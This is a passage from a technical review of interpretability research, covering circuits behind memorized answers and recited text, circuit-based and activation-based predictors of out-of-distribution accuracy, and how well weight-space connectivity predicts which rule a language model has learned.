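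### Circuits for memorized answers

None of these statistics shows how a network produces a wrong answer for one input while applying the right rule to similar inputs. Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025) studied this in *Reason to Rote*, using small transformers trained on two tasks with a few wrong answers mixed in. The tasks were adding four-digit numbers and answering questions such as "Who is the crush of Adam's mentor?", which requires first working out that the mentor is Drew.

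The addition network at first gave the correct sums even for the problems with wrong labels, although it had never seen those sums. It switched to the wrong sums only after about 5,000 training steps. For about half of the mislabeled problems, the researchers could still decode the correct first digit from the activations after the network's second-to-last stage of processing. The memorized digit mostly emerged in the final stage.

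Du and colleagues then used edge attribution patching to find one circuit for new problems and another for memorized ones. The two overlapped heavily, and the circuit for new problems was often a subset of the circuit for memorized ones. But the circuit for memorized addition problems included a very large number of the network's edges, which weakens this evidence, because a circuit that includes most of a network will contain almost any other.

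The interventions are more convincing. The network could recall a memorized answer about Adam by linking the question directly to the answer, without using the mentor's identity. But erasing the mentor's identity from the activations substantially reduced the probability of the memorized answer, which shows that the network's memorized exceptions relied on its reasoning. The erasure hurt answers to new questions even more.

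For addition, Du and colleagues traced the exceptions to individual neurons. One neuron responds to sums between 2,000 and 4,000 and between 7,000 and 9,000. On $3536+4028$, which equals 7564, its activation fell from 2.07 to 0.18 after the network memorized the wrong answer 6108. Its response to other problems became noisier but kept the same overall pattern. When they restored the earlier activations in the higher layers, memorization dropped sharply and accuracy on new problems returned to 100%.

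This fits the vision transformer, which gave the true labels after its flat directions were removed. In both cases the network learned the general rule first, then added corrections. Not all networks learn in this order. Grokking networks memorize first, and *Don't Forget! Decomposing the Training Dynamics of Memorization in Language Models* (2026) reports that the Pythia language models do much of their memorizing very early in training, before they show basic generalization.

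### Attempts to localize recitation

Recited text is harder to trace than a wrong sum because there is no obvious paired input to patch from. Lasy, Knees and Woltran (2025), in *Understanding Verbatim Memorization in LLMs Through Circuit Discovery*, looked for points where GPT-Neo-125M, a small language model, was about to either recite a Wikipedia passage or depart from it. They found a circuit of 141 edges, 0.43% of the total, for starting a recitation, and one of 14 edges for continuing it. Corrupting the 141 edges reduced the share of correctly continued passages from 97% to 12%. The 14-edge circuit also worked on other kinds of text, and corrupting it reduced the share from 90.5% to 4.5% on web pages.

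The 14 edges may have little to do with memorization. The paired inputs for that circuit differed only in the last token, for example a sentence about a weightlifter ending in either a period or "who". Any edges that carry the identity of the last token would change the model's prediction of the next one, whether or not the text was memorized. That would also explain why the circuit transferred so easily. Lasy and colleagues were skeptical of such a small circuit, and both circuits did poorly when the researchers replaced activations with zeros or averages instead of activations from the paired input.

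They also point to a conflict with earlier work. In 2024, Stoehr and colleagues used gradients to select the most implicated 0.1% of the same model's weights, changed them, and found memorized passages harder to corrupt than others. Lasy and colleagues' plausible but untested explanation is that a compact circuit triggers recitation while the text itself is spread across the model.

Researchers can reduce recitation of memorized text without identifying a full circuit. In *Output Vector Editing for Memorization Mitigation in Large Language Models*, Hakimi, Lei and colleagues (2026) find the few MLP neurons that most promote a memorized token and edit those neurons' output vectors. After at most five edits per passage, 24.45% of 634 passages could still be recovered from OLMo-7B within 21 attempts each. The closest earlier method left 32.02% recoverable and made about 75 times as many edits.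 *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026) reports that removing redundant attention heads also suppresses recitation in Pythia and GPT-2-XL.

A simple comparison of outputs is a strong competitor for finding memorized tokens. Zhang, Shang and Li (2026), in *Mitigating Memorization Where It Happens*, compare the probability that a model gives each token with the probability from a reference model that has seen less of the text:

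$$\omega_t=\log p_{\text{model}}(x_t\mid x_{<t})-\log p_{\text{ref}}(x_t\mid x_{<t}).$$

Both models predict "is" after "Alice's phone number", but only the one that has memorized the number predicts its digits. Scores from one pair of Pythia models predicted which tokens a larger Pythia model had learned from exposure to the text, with an AUROC of 0.95, compared with 0.48 for the model's own confidence. Zhang and colleagues use these scores to build a matrix of activations times gradients, and use its leading singular vectors to decide when and how to correct the model's activations. The method resembles the curvature edit, except that it uses a behavioral signal to choose the examples.

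### Prediction, explanation and a missing comparison

Curvature has been better at predicting how an intervention affects memorized data that nobody had identified. Hakimi and colleagues have to know a passage before they can suppress it, and Du and colleagues needed the list of wrong labels to find their circuits. The circuit work explains more, because it shows how a particular wrong answer displaces a right one that the network still computes. The curvature basis shows only that the responsible weights matter to few inputs.

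None of these studies computes the curvature basis and traces a circuit in the same network. Bernstein and colleagues came closest when they trained small transformers to infer a linear rule from examples in the prompt. When the training data contained too few rules, the transformers first learned to infer new rules, then lost that ability as they memorized the training rules. Keeping only the top Fisher directions in an MLP layer recovered about half of the lost ability, while doing the same to an attention layer only made performance worse. Earlier work on individual components had also traced this kind of memorization to the MLPs.

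Du and colleagues' addition network would suit a direct comparison because it is small and its memorizing neurons are known. If the averaging argument is right, the weight changes that suppress the neuron on $3536+4028$ should lie mostly in flat directions, and removing those directions should restore the correct answer, 7564. The overlap between the two circuits would not prevent this, because edge attribution patching treats a whole MLP as one component, whereas the curvature basis can separate directions inside its weight matrices.

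## Unfamiliar image domains: similarity scores against circuit comparison

*Can Circuit Alignment Predict OOD Generalization?* (Banerjee, Chaudhuri and colleagues, 2026) directly compares circuits with aggregate statistics in image classifiers. It ranks 48 classifiers by their predicted accuracy at recognizing objects in a style of picture they have never seen. The main dataset, PACS, has seven classes, such as dogs, horses and guitars, in four styles: photographs, art paintings, cartoons and sketches. Each classifier trains on three styles, and its accuracy on the fourth is its out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, which must be predicted from the three training styles alone.

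The 48 classifiers combine four architectures, four training objectives and three kinds of regularization. One objective, ERM, is ordinary training on all the images together. The other three are meant to help with new styles. IRM penalizes a network if rescaling its outputs would improve its fit to any single style. CORAL pushes the activations to have the same covariances in every style, and DANN trains the network so that a second network can't identify the style from the first network's activations.

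### A score built from circuits

Banerjee and colleagues freeze a pretrained network, insert a small trainable module called an *adapter* at three points near its end, and train only the adapters and the final classifier. To find the circuit for dogs in photographs, they zero each adapter neuron in turn, measure how much this lowers the "dog" output on dog photographs, and keep the 30 most influential neurons at each point. Then they zero each of these neurons and measure how the selected neurons at the next point respond. This gives a graph with about 83 edges, each weighted by the size of a response. For the transformer, the graph also includes attention heads.

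A *graph kernel* gives a similarity score for two such graphs. The default one counts small tree-shaped patterns and scales the result so that every graph has similarity 1 with itself. In the simplest version, suppose one graph contains a pattern three times and a second pattern once, while another graph contains each pattern twice. Their similarity is then

$$\frac{3\cdot 2+1\cdot 2}{\sqrt{3^2+1^2}\,\sqrt{2^2+2^2}}=\frac{8}{\sqrt{80}}\approx 0.89.$$

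Let $S_{ij}$ be the similarity between the circuit for class $i$ in one style and the circuit for class $j$ in another. With $c$ classes, the *Circuit Alignment Score* is

$$\text{CAS}=\frac{S_{11}+S_{22}+\dots+S_{cc}}{c}-\frac{\text{sum of all the other entries of }S}{c(c-1)}.$$

The score is high if the network recognizes dogs in the same way in both styles, and in a different way from horses. Suppose that for dogs and horses, in photographs and paintings, three classifiers have the matrices

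$$\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.3\\0.2&0.7\end{pmatrix},\qquad\begin{pmatrix}0.5&0.3\\0.2&0.4\end{pmatrix},\qquad\begin{pmatrix}0.8&0.6\\0.5&0.7\end{pmatrix}.$$

The first scores $0.75-0.25=0.50$. In the second, each animal's circuit changes more between the styles, which lowers the score to $0.45-0.25=0.20$. In the third, the circuits for dogs and horses are more alike, which also gives $0.75-0.55=0.20$. Because the last two scores are equal, one needs the matrix to tell which problem a classifier has.

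For each classifier, Banerjee and colleagues average this score over pairs of training styles.

### How well it ranked the classifiers

The table shows rank correlations with OOD accuracy on PACS and two harder datasets, Office-Home (65 classes, four styles) and DomainNet (345 classes, six styles). SVCCA is CCA performed after discarding the directions with the least variance, and RSA correlates two tables of distances between inputs. Sharpness measures loss curvature, and spectral complexity depends mainly on each layer's largest singular value.

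| | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Alignment Score | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Accuracy on new images in the training styles | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| CKA | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
| SVCCA | 0.23 | 0.22 | 0.18 |
| RSA | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Sharpness | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.13 |
| Spectral complexity | $-0.19$ | $-0.15$ | $-0.16$ |

If the relationships are roughly bivariate normal, a rank correlation of 0.88 means the score puts about 85% of pairs of classifiers in the right order. Plain accuracy on the training styles orders about 77% correctly and CKA about 70%, compared with 50% for guessing. None of the aggregate statistics in the table did better than plain accuracy, which doesn't require looking inside the network.

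At least on cartoons, the circuit score's practical gain over plain accuracy was smaller than one would expect from the correlations. Finding the best classifier would require testing the top five by circuit score, compared with the top seven by plain accuracy.

Some of the published numbers are inconsistent. The six DomainNet results average 0.76, not the published 0.79, and Banerjee and colleagues state that every result was above 0.77, although the result on quick line drawings was 0.68. Their significance test used only ten random permutations, so its p-value could not fall below about 0.09. But the circuit score beat plain accuracy on all ten styles of the two harder datasets, so its lead is probably real.

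Differences between training objectives can't fully explain why the score tracks OOD accuracy, because the score still ranked classifiers well when the objective was held fixed, with correlations of 0.89 to 0.96. They may explain part of it, since ERM classifiers had low scores and low OOD accuracy, IRM classifiers had high scores and high accuracy, and the others were in between. Banerjee and colleagues don't give the correlations within each objective for CKA or plain accuracy.

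The score also behaved sensibly in a more controlled test, which used an image generator to gradually turn paintings into photographs with the same content. The circuit score fell steadily as the images moved further from the original paintings, for all four architectures and all three graph kernels tested.

### A theorem about rerouted networks

Banerjee and colleagues argue that scores like CKA had to fail. Suppose a score compares two sets of circuits, $\mathcal C_1$ and $\mathcal C_2$, using only the activations $\phi$ that they produce:

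$$\mu(\mathcal C_1,\mathcal C_2)=\tilde\mu\big(\phi(\mathcal C_1),\phi(\mathcal C_2)\big).$$

Their theorem states that some robust set $\mathcal C_2$ and some non-robust set $\mathcal C_3$ then get the same score against $\mathcal C_1$. The proof starts with $\mathcal C_2=\mathcal C_1$, which is trivially robust. It then builds $\mathcal C_3$ by sending the computation through other neurons that produce the same activations in the last hidden layer. Large networks have enough spare neurons for this. Since $\phi$ is the same for $\mathcal C_2$ and $\mathcal C_3$, any calculation based on $\phi$ gives the same result for both.

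That step is correct, but almost by definition, and the conclusion depends on what "robust" means. Banerjee and colleagues call a network robust if its circuits keep the same graph across styles, whether or not it stays accurate. But if a rerouted network has the same activations in its last hidden layer on a picture, it also makes the same prediction. This kind of rerouting does no harm by itself, so a score that does not detect it has not missed an error. The proof also covers only that layer. Scores computed on earlier layers might well detect that other neurons are active.

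The theorem would matter if two networks had the same activations on the training styles but different accuracy on a new style. Such pairs are easy to construct. The shape and background classifiers for lions and huskies could have identical activations on every ordinary photograph, but they would classify a lion in snow differently.

However, the Circuit Alignment Score could also miss this difference, because it compares each network with itself across the training styles. If lions stand on grass in the photographs, paintings and cartoons, the background classifier can use one unchanging circuit for lions and another for huskies, and score as high as the shape classifier. The score can expose a shortcut only if the network handles it differently in different training styles.

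The similarity score may also miss the rerouting in the theorem. According to the appendix, the graph kernels take each neuron's importance and the edge weights as input, but not the neuron's identity. Moving a computation to a different set of identically connected neurons would therefore give the same graph and the same score.

It is not yet known whether harmful pairs are common in trained networks. The closest example in the paper comes from the clip art in Office-Home, where DANN classifiers were much more accurate than ERM classifiers with nearly the same CKA. This fits the theorem, but all the classifiers had a CKA between about 0.70 and 0.88, so CKA may simply have been too coarse. A direct test would be to select classifiers whose activations match closely on the training styles and check whether the circuit score still predicts which ones fail.

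### Was the comparison fair to CKA?

It is unclear what the similarity scores measured. The main text describes computing CKA, SVCCA and RSA on numerical embeddings of the extracted circuits, while the appendix describes using activations from the last hidden layer. If the main text is right, the experiment did not test CKA as people normally use it.

Using CKA on activations would also require pairing images across styles, but a photograph of a dog has no natural partner among the sketches. If images were paired at random within each class, CKA would measure little beyond how the classes are arranged. Embedding the circuits avoids this problem because it gives one row per class in each style, but PACS has only seven classes, and seven rows are very little data for CKA.

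CORAL and DANN also put activation-based scores at a disadvantage because they directly train the activations to look alike in every style. Half of the classifiers had therefore been optimized for something close to what CKA measures, which could make CKA less informative about accuracy even if no network had rerouted its computation.

Unlike CKA, the circuit score also uses class labels. A fairer baseline would compare the average activations for each class in two styles, then subtract the similarity between different classes from the similarity between matching classes. If this did as well as the circuit score, the circuit score's advantage over CKA would come from the labels and the subtraction, and there would be no need to extract circuits. Banerjee and colleagues do not report such a test.

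The circuit comparison method is described as predicting from the weights alone, but it requires labeled images from several styles. With only one style, its correlation with OOD accuracy was about 0.39 to 0.52. It also needs more than 6,000 forward passes per class for ResNet50, while CKA needs one pass over the images.

Banerjee and colleagues chose their settings partly by how well they predicted OOD accuracy. On PACS, the correlation peaked at 30 neurons per layer, and it was 0.71 with five and 0.83 with 164. On the other datasets it peaked at 60 and 164, so they used those numbers. Their other reason for these choices, which doesn't involve OOD accuracy, is that adding more neurons barely improves the circuit's own accuracy. Tuning probably explains only a few points of the correlation.

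The choice of graph kernel mattered more. A random-walk kernel reached 0.75, 0.69 and 0.64 on the three datasets, hardly better than plain accuracy, so it is difficult to credit the result to circuits in general. The final score is itself a single number computed with a kernel, and using it doesn't require understanding any of the circuits. Unlike the other statistics, it is computed only after the researchers locate the important neurons by experiment.

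The mathematical guarantee adds little to the correlations. Let $m$ be the average difference between two classifiers' scores over all possible styles, and $\sigma$ the standard deviation of that difference. The probability of ranking them in the wrong order after sampling $M$ styles is then at most

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{M\,m^2}.$$

With three styles and $\sigma=m$, this gives a bound of one third. The formula shows that averaging over more styles reduces noise if the styles are random draws from some population, but photographs, paintings and cartoons are not random draws. To link this result to OOD accuracy, Banerjee and colleagues assume that more accurate classifiers always have higher average scores. They support this assumption with an argument about perfectly accurate networks, and that argument requires some pictures to belong to both styles. They then check the assumption using the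 correlations in the table, so the evidence for the link is still those correlations.

### Activations that do predict failure

Other work shows that activations can contain useful information about unfamiliar data. In *Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers*, Chou, Kirsanov and colleagues (2026) trained networks of five architectures, with many different settings, on datasets such as the ten-class CIFAR-10. They tested how well a linear classifier could use each network's last hidden layer to recognize classes the network had not been trained on, such as those of CIFAR-100. Networks with nearly the same accuracy on the original classes often differed a lot on the new ones.

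The best predictors described the cloud of activations that each original class forms. Chou and colleagues start from the number of randomly chosen dimensions needed to keep the classes linearly separable half of the time. For $P$ classes it is

$$N_{\text{crit}}=\frac{P\,D}{\Psi\,(1+R^{-2})},$$

where $D$ is the effective dimension of the clouds, $R$ is their effective radius and $\Psi$ is a "utility" between 0 and 1. All three give more weight to the points that matter most for telling the classes apart. With $P=2$, $D=10$, $R=1$ and $\Psi=0.5$, the classes need 20 dimensions, and halving $D$ reduces this to ten.

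A lower dimension therefore makes the original classes easier to separate, but lower dimension and lower utility both predicted worse results on new classes. Chou and colleagues suggest that these networks had specialized too much. This is plausible, since a network that discards everything irrelevant to its ten original classes keeps less information that could help separate new ones.

They then applied the finding to 20 ImageNet architectures for which PyTorch offers an older and a newer set of weights. The newer weights are always more accurate on ImageNet, but the older weights did better on unfamiliar datasets where they had higher dimension and utility. In those cases, the aggregate statistics identified the better weights when ImageNet accuracy did not, without any data from the new task. However, new classes are a different problem from new styles, and nobody has run these measures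 and the Circuit Alignment Score on the same networks.

### Deep and shallow circuits

An earlier circuit-based predictor makes a simpler measurement. Peng, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Inside-Out*, estimate how much each edge in a vision transformer matters, using a version of edge attribution patching that averages gradients over several steps. Their *dependency depth bias* is, roughly,

$$\log\frac{\text{total weight of deep connections}}{\text{total weight of shallow connections}}.$$

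If the deep connections add up to 6 and the shallow ones to 2, the result is $\log(6/2) = \log 3 \approx 1.1$. Networks with a higher value tended to do better on unfamiliar data, perhaps because early layers respond to textures and colors that change from one dataset to the next.

The rank correlations below are averages over the tasks in the supplement to *Inside-Out*. Terra Incognita contains wildlife photographs from different camera locations, and Camelyon17 contains tissue slides from different hospitals. The spectrum exponent measures how fast the eigenvalues of the activations' covariance matrix fall off.

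| | PACS | Terra Incognita | Camelyon17 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency depth bias | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| Accuracy on familiar data | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.67 |
| Spectrum exponent | $-0.64$ | $-0.48$ | $-0.26$ |
| Sharpness | 0.07 | 0.58 | 0.08 |

On PACS, the circuits were hardly better than plain accuracy, although plain accuracy did much worse on PACS in Banerjee and colleagues' experiment. The difference probably comes from which networks were tested. Peng and colleagues included both transformers trained from scratch, which averaged 20% OOD accuracy, and pretrained ones, which averaged almost 70%. Almost any measure of quality can tell these two groups apart. The circuits beat plain accuracy by more on the wildlife photographs and tissue slides.

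The spectrum exponent was moderately informative on PACS. Its sign agrees with Chou and colleagues' result, since a fast-falling spectrum means the activations vary in fewer directions. Sharpness was useless on two of the datasets and fairly good on the third.

Depth bias was evaluated on the same tasks that Peng and colleagues used to find it. They checked which connections between layers correlated with higher OOD accuracy, and set the boundary between deep and shallow layers where the correlation was highest. A new dataset with the boundary fixed in advance would be a better test. In Banerjee and colleagues' comparison, depth bias reached 0.89 on PACS, 0.79 on Office-Home and 0.63 on DomainNet, while the Circuit Alignment Score reached 0.91, 0.83 and 0.74 on the same kind of transformer.

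Peng and colleagues' second measure, the *circuit shift score*, monitors a model already in use. It compares the model's circuit on familiar images with its circuit on incoming ones, for example by checking whether the same edges rank as most important. In Banerjee and colleagues' comparison, it did best on PACS, at 0.98, and slightly worse than the Circuit Alignment Score on the other two datasets. The circuit shift score requires images from the new style but not their labels. Extracting the circuit for a batch of 32 images takes about 1.6 seconds, 13 times as long as running the model on them.

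### Which circuit?

All these predictors depend on a network having a definite circuit that a researcher can extract and compare. Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, tested this assumption on networks that computed simple logical functions and were small enough for them to check every possible explanation. In every case, several different circuits reproduced the network's behavior, and a single circuit could have several interpretations. More than one algorithm also passed causal tests of whether the network implemented it.

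This is a bigger problem for explanation than for prediction. If five circuits reproduce a behavior equally well, a researcher who finds one of them can't conclude that the network works that way. But a score that compares circuits can still be useful if the same procedure picks them consistently in every style. The circuits in *Inside-Out* were only partly faithful. Their error on Waterbirds was 0.24, where 0 is perfect and randomly chosen edges get 0.75. A slower method reached 0.05, but Peng and colleagues judged it too computationally demanding.

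Depth bias is more vulnerable to extraction errors, because its value depends on where the extraction method locates the computation. *Cross layer transcoders are incentivized to learn unfaithful circuits*, a LessWrong post, examines transcoders that replace a network's MLPs with more readable components. In a toy network with a known multi-step circuit, the transcoder produced a sum of one-step circuits with the same behavior. Peng and colleagues used a different method, but the example shows that extraction can make a deep computation look shallow.

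Circuits can also change with the examples used to find them. Banerjee and colleagues measured this by extracting circuits from different subsets of the same PACS style. The average dissimilarity was 0.10 within a style and 0.50 between styles, so most of the between-style dissimilarity isn't sampling noise. They fixed the random seeds, so this doesn't show how much circuits vary between training runs.

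The noise itself may help predict accuracy on new styles. It was lowest for IRM classifiers, which were the most accurate, and highest for ERM classifiers, which were the least accurate. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (Sun, 2025) uses a similar idea to predict generalization in language models, by checking whether a model uses the same circuit on different inputs to a task. If stability within one style predicted OOD accuracy nearly as well as the Circuit Alignment Score, researchers would not need several training styles.

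It is also possible to keep only the stable parts of a circuit. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, run an existing discovery method many times, each time deleting every example with probability $p$. They include a component if it appears in more than a share $\tau$ of the runs, exclude it if it is absent from more than that share, and otherwise leave it undecided. With high confidence, every decision to include or exclude stays the same after up to

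$$r=\left\lfloor\frac{\log(1.5-\tau)}{\log p}\right\rfloor$$

additions, removals or replacements of examples. With $\tau=0.9$ and $p=0.9$, $r$ is 4. With $p=0.5$ it is 0, so a useful guarantee requires runs that each use only a small part of the data.

The guarantee concerns which components the method selects, and a method could consistently select the wrong ones. The experiments suggest that stability still helps. For one ImageNet class, the African crocodile, certification kept neurons that respond to teeth and dropped one that responds to birds. On unfamiliar images, certified circuits were up to 56% more accurate than ordinary ones and used up to 41% fewer neurons. These are the largest gains, and the accuracy figure is for the extracted circuit, not the full network. The network may still use birds to recognize crocodiles even if its certified circuit omits the bird neuron, so someone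 checking for shortcuts would also need to examine the components that certification removed.

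## Grammar rules and surface heuristics: predicting which one a language model learned

Researchers tried to predict how often an image classifier would fail on an unfamiliar style. For some language tasks, they can ask more specifically which of two rules a model will apply. Suppose a model must decide whether a string of brackets is valid. The counting rule accepts a string with as many closing brackets as opening ones. The nesting rule also requires that, reading from the left, the closing brackets never outnumber the opening ones. Both rules accept `(())` and reject `()))`, and a model trained only on strings where the rules agree could learn either. The string `())(` distinguishes the rules because only the counting rule accepts it.

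English questions pose the same problem. A model can form them by moving the first auxiliary verb to the front (the surface rule) or by moving the main clause's auxiliary verb (the structural rule). Both rules turn "My unicorn does move the dogs that do wait" into "Does my unicorn move the dogs that do wait?" For "My unicorn who doesn't sing does move", however, the surface rule produces "Doesn't my unicorn who sing does move?", while the structural rule correctly produces "Does my unicorn who doesn't sing move?"

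Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025), in *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, trained 270 small transformers on strings of brackets and studied another 79 that form questions. The bracket models had one to three layers and differed in number of attention heads, weight decay and random seed. All reached at least 99% accuracy on strings like those in training. On 1,000 strings where the counting rule and the nesting rule give different answers, 66 models followed the counting rule every time, 28 followed the nesting rule at least 90% of the time, and many fell in between.

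Eighteen one-layer models instead accepted a deciding string if it began with an opening bracket, although this rule would have failed on half of the invalid familiar strings. This behavior appeared only in models trained without weight decay, and no test on familiar strings would have revealed it. Li and colleagues suspect that a mechanism from early in training survived without affecting familiar inputs.

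### Attention to misplaced brackets

An attention head distributes weights that sum to 1 over the earlier tokens. Li and colleagues looked at the weights from the end of the string, where the model gives its answer. Let $o(j)$ and $c(j)$ be the numbers of opening and closing brackets up to position $j$. A position is a *violation* if $c(j)>o(j)$, as at the third bracket of `())(`. A head tracks violations on a string if some threshold $t$ separates the two kinds of position perfectly, so that either

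$$a(j)\ge t \iff c(j)>o(j)\qquad\text{or}\qquad a(j)\ge t \iff c(j)\le o(j),$$

where $a(j)$ is the attention to position $j$. The researchers call a head *hierarchical* if it does this on at least 80% of the strings that contain both kinds of position. They can check this on familiar strings, since many of the invalid ones contain violations.

Among the 180 models with two or three layers, 96% of those with a hierarchical head on familiar strings rejected most deciding strings, as the nesting rule requires. Checking for this head missed about a third of the models that rejected most deciding strings. For questions, the corresponding head attends to the main clause's auxiliary just before the model writes the question, and 76% of the models with such a head mostly followed the structural rule.

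For questions, knowing whether a model has the head improves predictions only slightly. The published figures imply that 53 of the 79 models mostly followed the structural rule, 45 of the 59 with the head and 8 of the 20 without it. Predicting from the head is therefore right for 72% of models, while predicting the structural rule for every model is right for 67%.

For brackets, Li and colleagues also compared the head with simpler predictors on models held out from fitting. The table gives AUROC, where random guessing scores 0.5.

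| | Random held-out models | Models with unseen training settings |
|---|---|---|
| Hierarchical head | 0.85 | 0.73 |
| General attention statistics | 0.88 | 0.75 |
| Depth, width and weight decay | 0.95 | 0.54 |

If someone has already trained similar models with the same settings, the settings predict the rule better than any internal signal does. Internal signals help when the settings are new, but they are only moderately accurate. Part of their drop in accuracy may come from the test on new settings, which had to exclude one-layer models. Those models are easy to predict because none of them has a hierarchical head or learns the nesting rule.

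The general statistics matter most for the comparison between circuits and aggregates. They include the largest attention weight and the share of attention on the last tenth of the string, summarized over all heads. Computing them doesn't require knowing what a violation is, yet they predicted the rule as well as the hand-designed pattern did. Making these predictions requires a set of training models whose behavior on deciding strings is known.

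### Prediction without causation

To test whether the hierarchical heads carry out the nesting rule, Li and colleagues forced every head to attend equally to all earlier tokens. The effect depended on the type of head. *Violation-detecting* heads always attend more to violations, and models with these heads followed the nesting rule less after the ablation, as expected. *Sign-matching* heads attend to violations only if the string's last position is itself a violation, and to the other positions otherwise. Models with these heads followed the nesting rule more after the ablation. Ablating one head at a time had similar but smaller effects.

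The example `())(` suggests a reason. Its last position is not a violation, so a sign-matching head attends to the first, second and fourth brackets and away from the third, which shows that the string is invalid. The same holds for every deciding string, since they all end with equal counts of opening and closing brackets. Such a head might develop while a model learns about nesting and then interfere on unfamiliar kinds of strings. Li and colleagues similarly conjecture that these heads are either side effects of learning the rule or malfunction on unfamiliar data.

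The reversal depends on which strings the researchers use to classify heads. It appears when they classify heads by their attention on the deciding strings. When they use familiar strings, as a real prediction must, ablating either type of head tends to weaken the nesting rule. The difference may arise because a quarter of the heads that match signs on familiar strings switch to detecting violations on deciding ones. The pattern on deciding strings still predicts the nesting rule while suppressing it, so a pattern can predict a rule without causing it. This is less clear for the pattern on familiar strings, which is the one that would be useful in advance.

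In the question models, ablating the relevant heads changed behavior on deciding sentences by less than one percentage point. Li and colleagues therefore describe the reversal as proof that such cases exist, not as a general result.

A correlate like this can help predict which rule a model learned, but changing it is a poor way to fix the model. Strengthening a model's sign-matching heads to make it follow the nesting rule more closely would probably have the opposite effect. The prediction is also only as reliable as the link between the heads and the rule, which can change with the training setup.

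Circuit analysis has a related weakness, because a researcher who tested a head only on familiar data could easily conclude that it did nothing. Flattening attention lowered accuracy on familiar strings by only 0.6% on average, and a model's loss of accuracy there correlated only weakly (0.24) with its change on deciding strings.

### Straight paths between classifiers

In an earlier study of the same kind of problem, *BERTs of a feather do not generalize together*, McCoy, Min and Linzen (2019) fine-tuned 100 copies of BERT on MNLI, where a model must decide whether one sentence implies another. They did not look at any component of the models. The copies differed only in random seed and scored almost the same on MNLI. But their accuracy ranged from 5% to 55% on pairs such as "The doctor advised the president" and "The president advised the doctor", which share all their words although neither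 implies the other. A model that relies on word overlap gets these pairs wrong.

Juneja, Bansal and colleagues (2022), in *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies*, compared these models by averaging their weights. For two models with weights $\theta_A$ and $\theta_B$, they measured the loss $L$ on MNLI at regular steps along the straight line between them. The *barrier* is the largest amount by which the loss rises above a straight-line average of the two ends:

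$$B=\max_{0\le\alpha\le1}\Big[L\big(\alpha\theta_A+(1-\alpha)\theta_B\big)-\alpha L(\theta_A)-(1-\alpha)L(\theta_B)\Big].$$

If the losses at five equally spaced points are 0.5, 0.3, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.5, the barrier is zero because the loss never exceeds 0.5. But the loss still rises by 0.1 in the middle. Juneja and colleagues therefore used the *convexity gap*, the largest barrier on any part of the line, which is 0.1 here.

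The lions and huskies model shows why a barrier might reveal a strategy. The shape classifier has weights $(3,1)$ and the background classifier $(1,3)$, and both output 5 for an ordinary lion. Halfway between them, at $(2,2)$, the output is 4. If the target is 5, the barrier between the two strategies can be detected with ordinary photographs alone. But $(3,1)$ and $(3,-1)$ compute the same function, and halfway between them the output is 4.5. A barrier can therefore also separate two networks that behave identically.

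Clustering the BERT models by convexity gap produced one group of 88 and another of 12. Average accuracy on the word-overlap pairs was 30.1% in the larger group and 9.6% in the smaller one, while accuracy on MNLI was 84.4% and 83.9%. Both groups did worse than guessing on the word-overlap pairs, so even the larger group had not mastered grammar. It tended to rely on a different heuristic that requires some awareness of structure, treating any complete phrase or clause from the first sentence as implied by that sentence.

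The smaller cluster did not include every model that relied on word overlap. All 12 of its models scored below about 16% on these pairs, but if scores in the larger cluster follow a bell curve, about nine models there did too. A model's position relative to the two clusters correlated with its word-overlap accuracy. The correlation had a magnitude of 0.65 when the researchers measured loss on 256 examples, and was stronger with 512. Using the plain barrier reduced the magnitude to 0.49. Sharpness, the curvature measure that did poorly on image classifiers, was a poor predictor here too.

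A simpler statistic, the ordinary distance between two models' weights, did about as well. It also produced strong clusters that matched behavior, and it requires no data. In the lions and huskies model, the barrier between two classifiers that fit the training data depends only on that distance. In BERT, Juneja and colleagues found that the barrier grew with distance at different rates within and between groups, so it doesn't depend on distance alone. They don't show that it predicts behavior better than distance does.

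### Where the clusters fail to appear

The evidence outside MNLI was weaker. In a duplicate-question task, two clusters differed by only 0.012 in F1, a measure of accuracy, on questions with rearranged words. They differed more clearly on ordinary test data, so overall model quality could explain the split. In a task of judging whether sentences are grammatical, only one of 48 models stood apart from the rest. RoBERTa, a version of BERT with longer pretraining, showed no clear clusters on MNLI, and training BERT's output layer before the rest of the model largely removed BERT's clusters.

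Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding the Inner Workings of Language Models Through Representation Dissimilarity*, returned to the original BERT models and compared the ten best and ten worst on word overlap. CKA computed only on MNLI sentences, on which both groups do equally well, separated the groups in the later layers. The benchmark with colored dots lacked this kind of test. However, the researchers selected the two groups by their known behavior and did not try to find them automatically.

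In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity*, Lubana, Bigelow and colleagues (2022) found loss barriers between image classifiers that relied on a planted cue and those trained without it, even after reordering neurons to match. They argue that a barrier that remains after reordering implies different mechanisms. However, the absence of a barrier does not imply that the mechanisms are the same. In *How Good is a Single Basin?*, Lion (2024) built sets of varied models that were all connected to one another by straight, low-loss paths.

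Chance can also create barriers. In *The Butterfly Effect*, Kwok, Altıntaş and colleagues (2025) changed a single weight in one copy of a network early in training, then trained the changed and unchanged copies on the same data in the same order. A barrier reliably formed between them. Pretrained models were far more stable, but more pretraining sometimes made language models less stable. RoBERTa's longer pretraining therefore may not explain its lack of clusters.

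The most recent uses are on larger models but don't settle the question. *On Potentiality and Actuality Of Foundation Models* (2026) compared two versions of each of 11 models, both trained to show the same behavior, one on outside answers and the other on the model's own responses to a system prompt. The worst-performing point on the line between the two versions' weights kept a median of 98% of the gain from training. This supports the idea that models with the same behavior tend to be connected.

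Lee, Lee and Hwang (2026), in *Localizing Cross-Lingual Generalization in Parameter Space*, fine-tuned models with 8 to 9 billion weights in English and in other languages. Pairs of models were mostly connected for sentence inference and question answering, but mostly not for mathematics. The mathematics result comes from four pairs, and only two of them had a real barrier. In the other two, accuracy rose along the path from the English model to the other model. The definition of "connected" also required equal accuracy in the target language, so it partly includes the behavior that connectedness is supposed to explain.

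### Judging a single model

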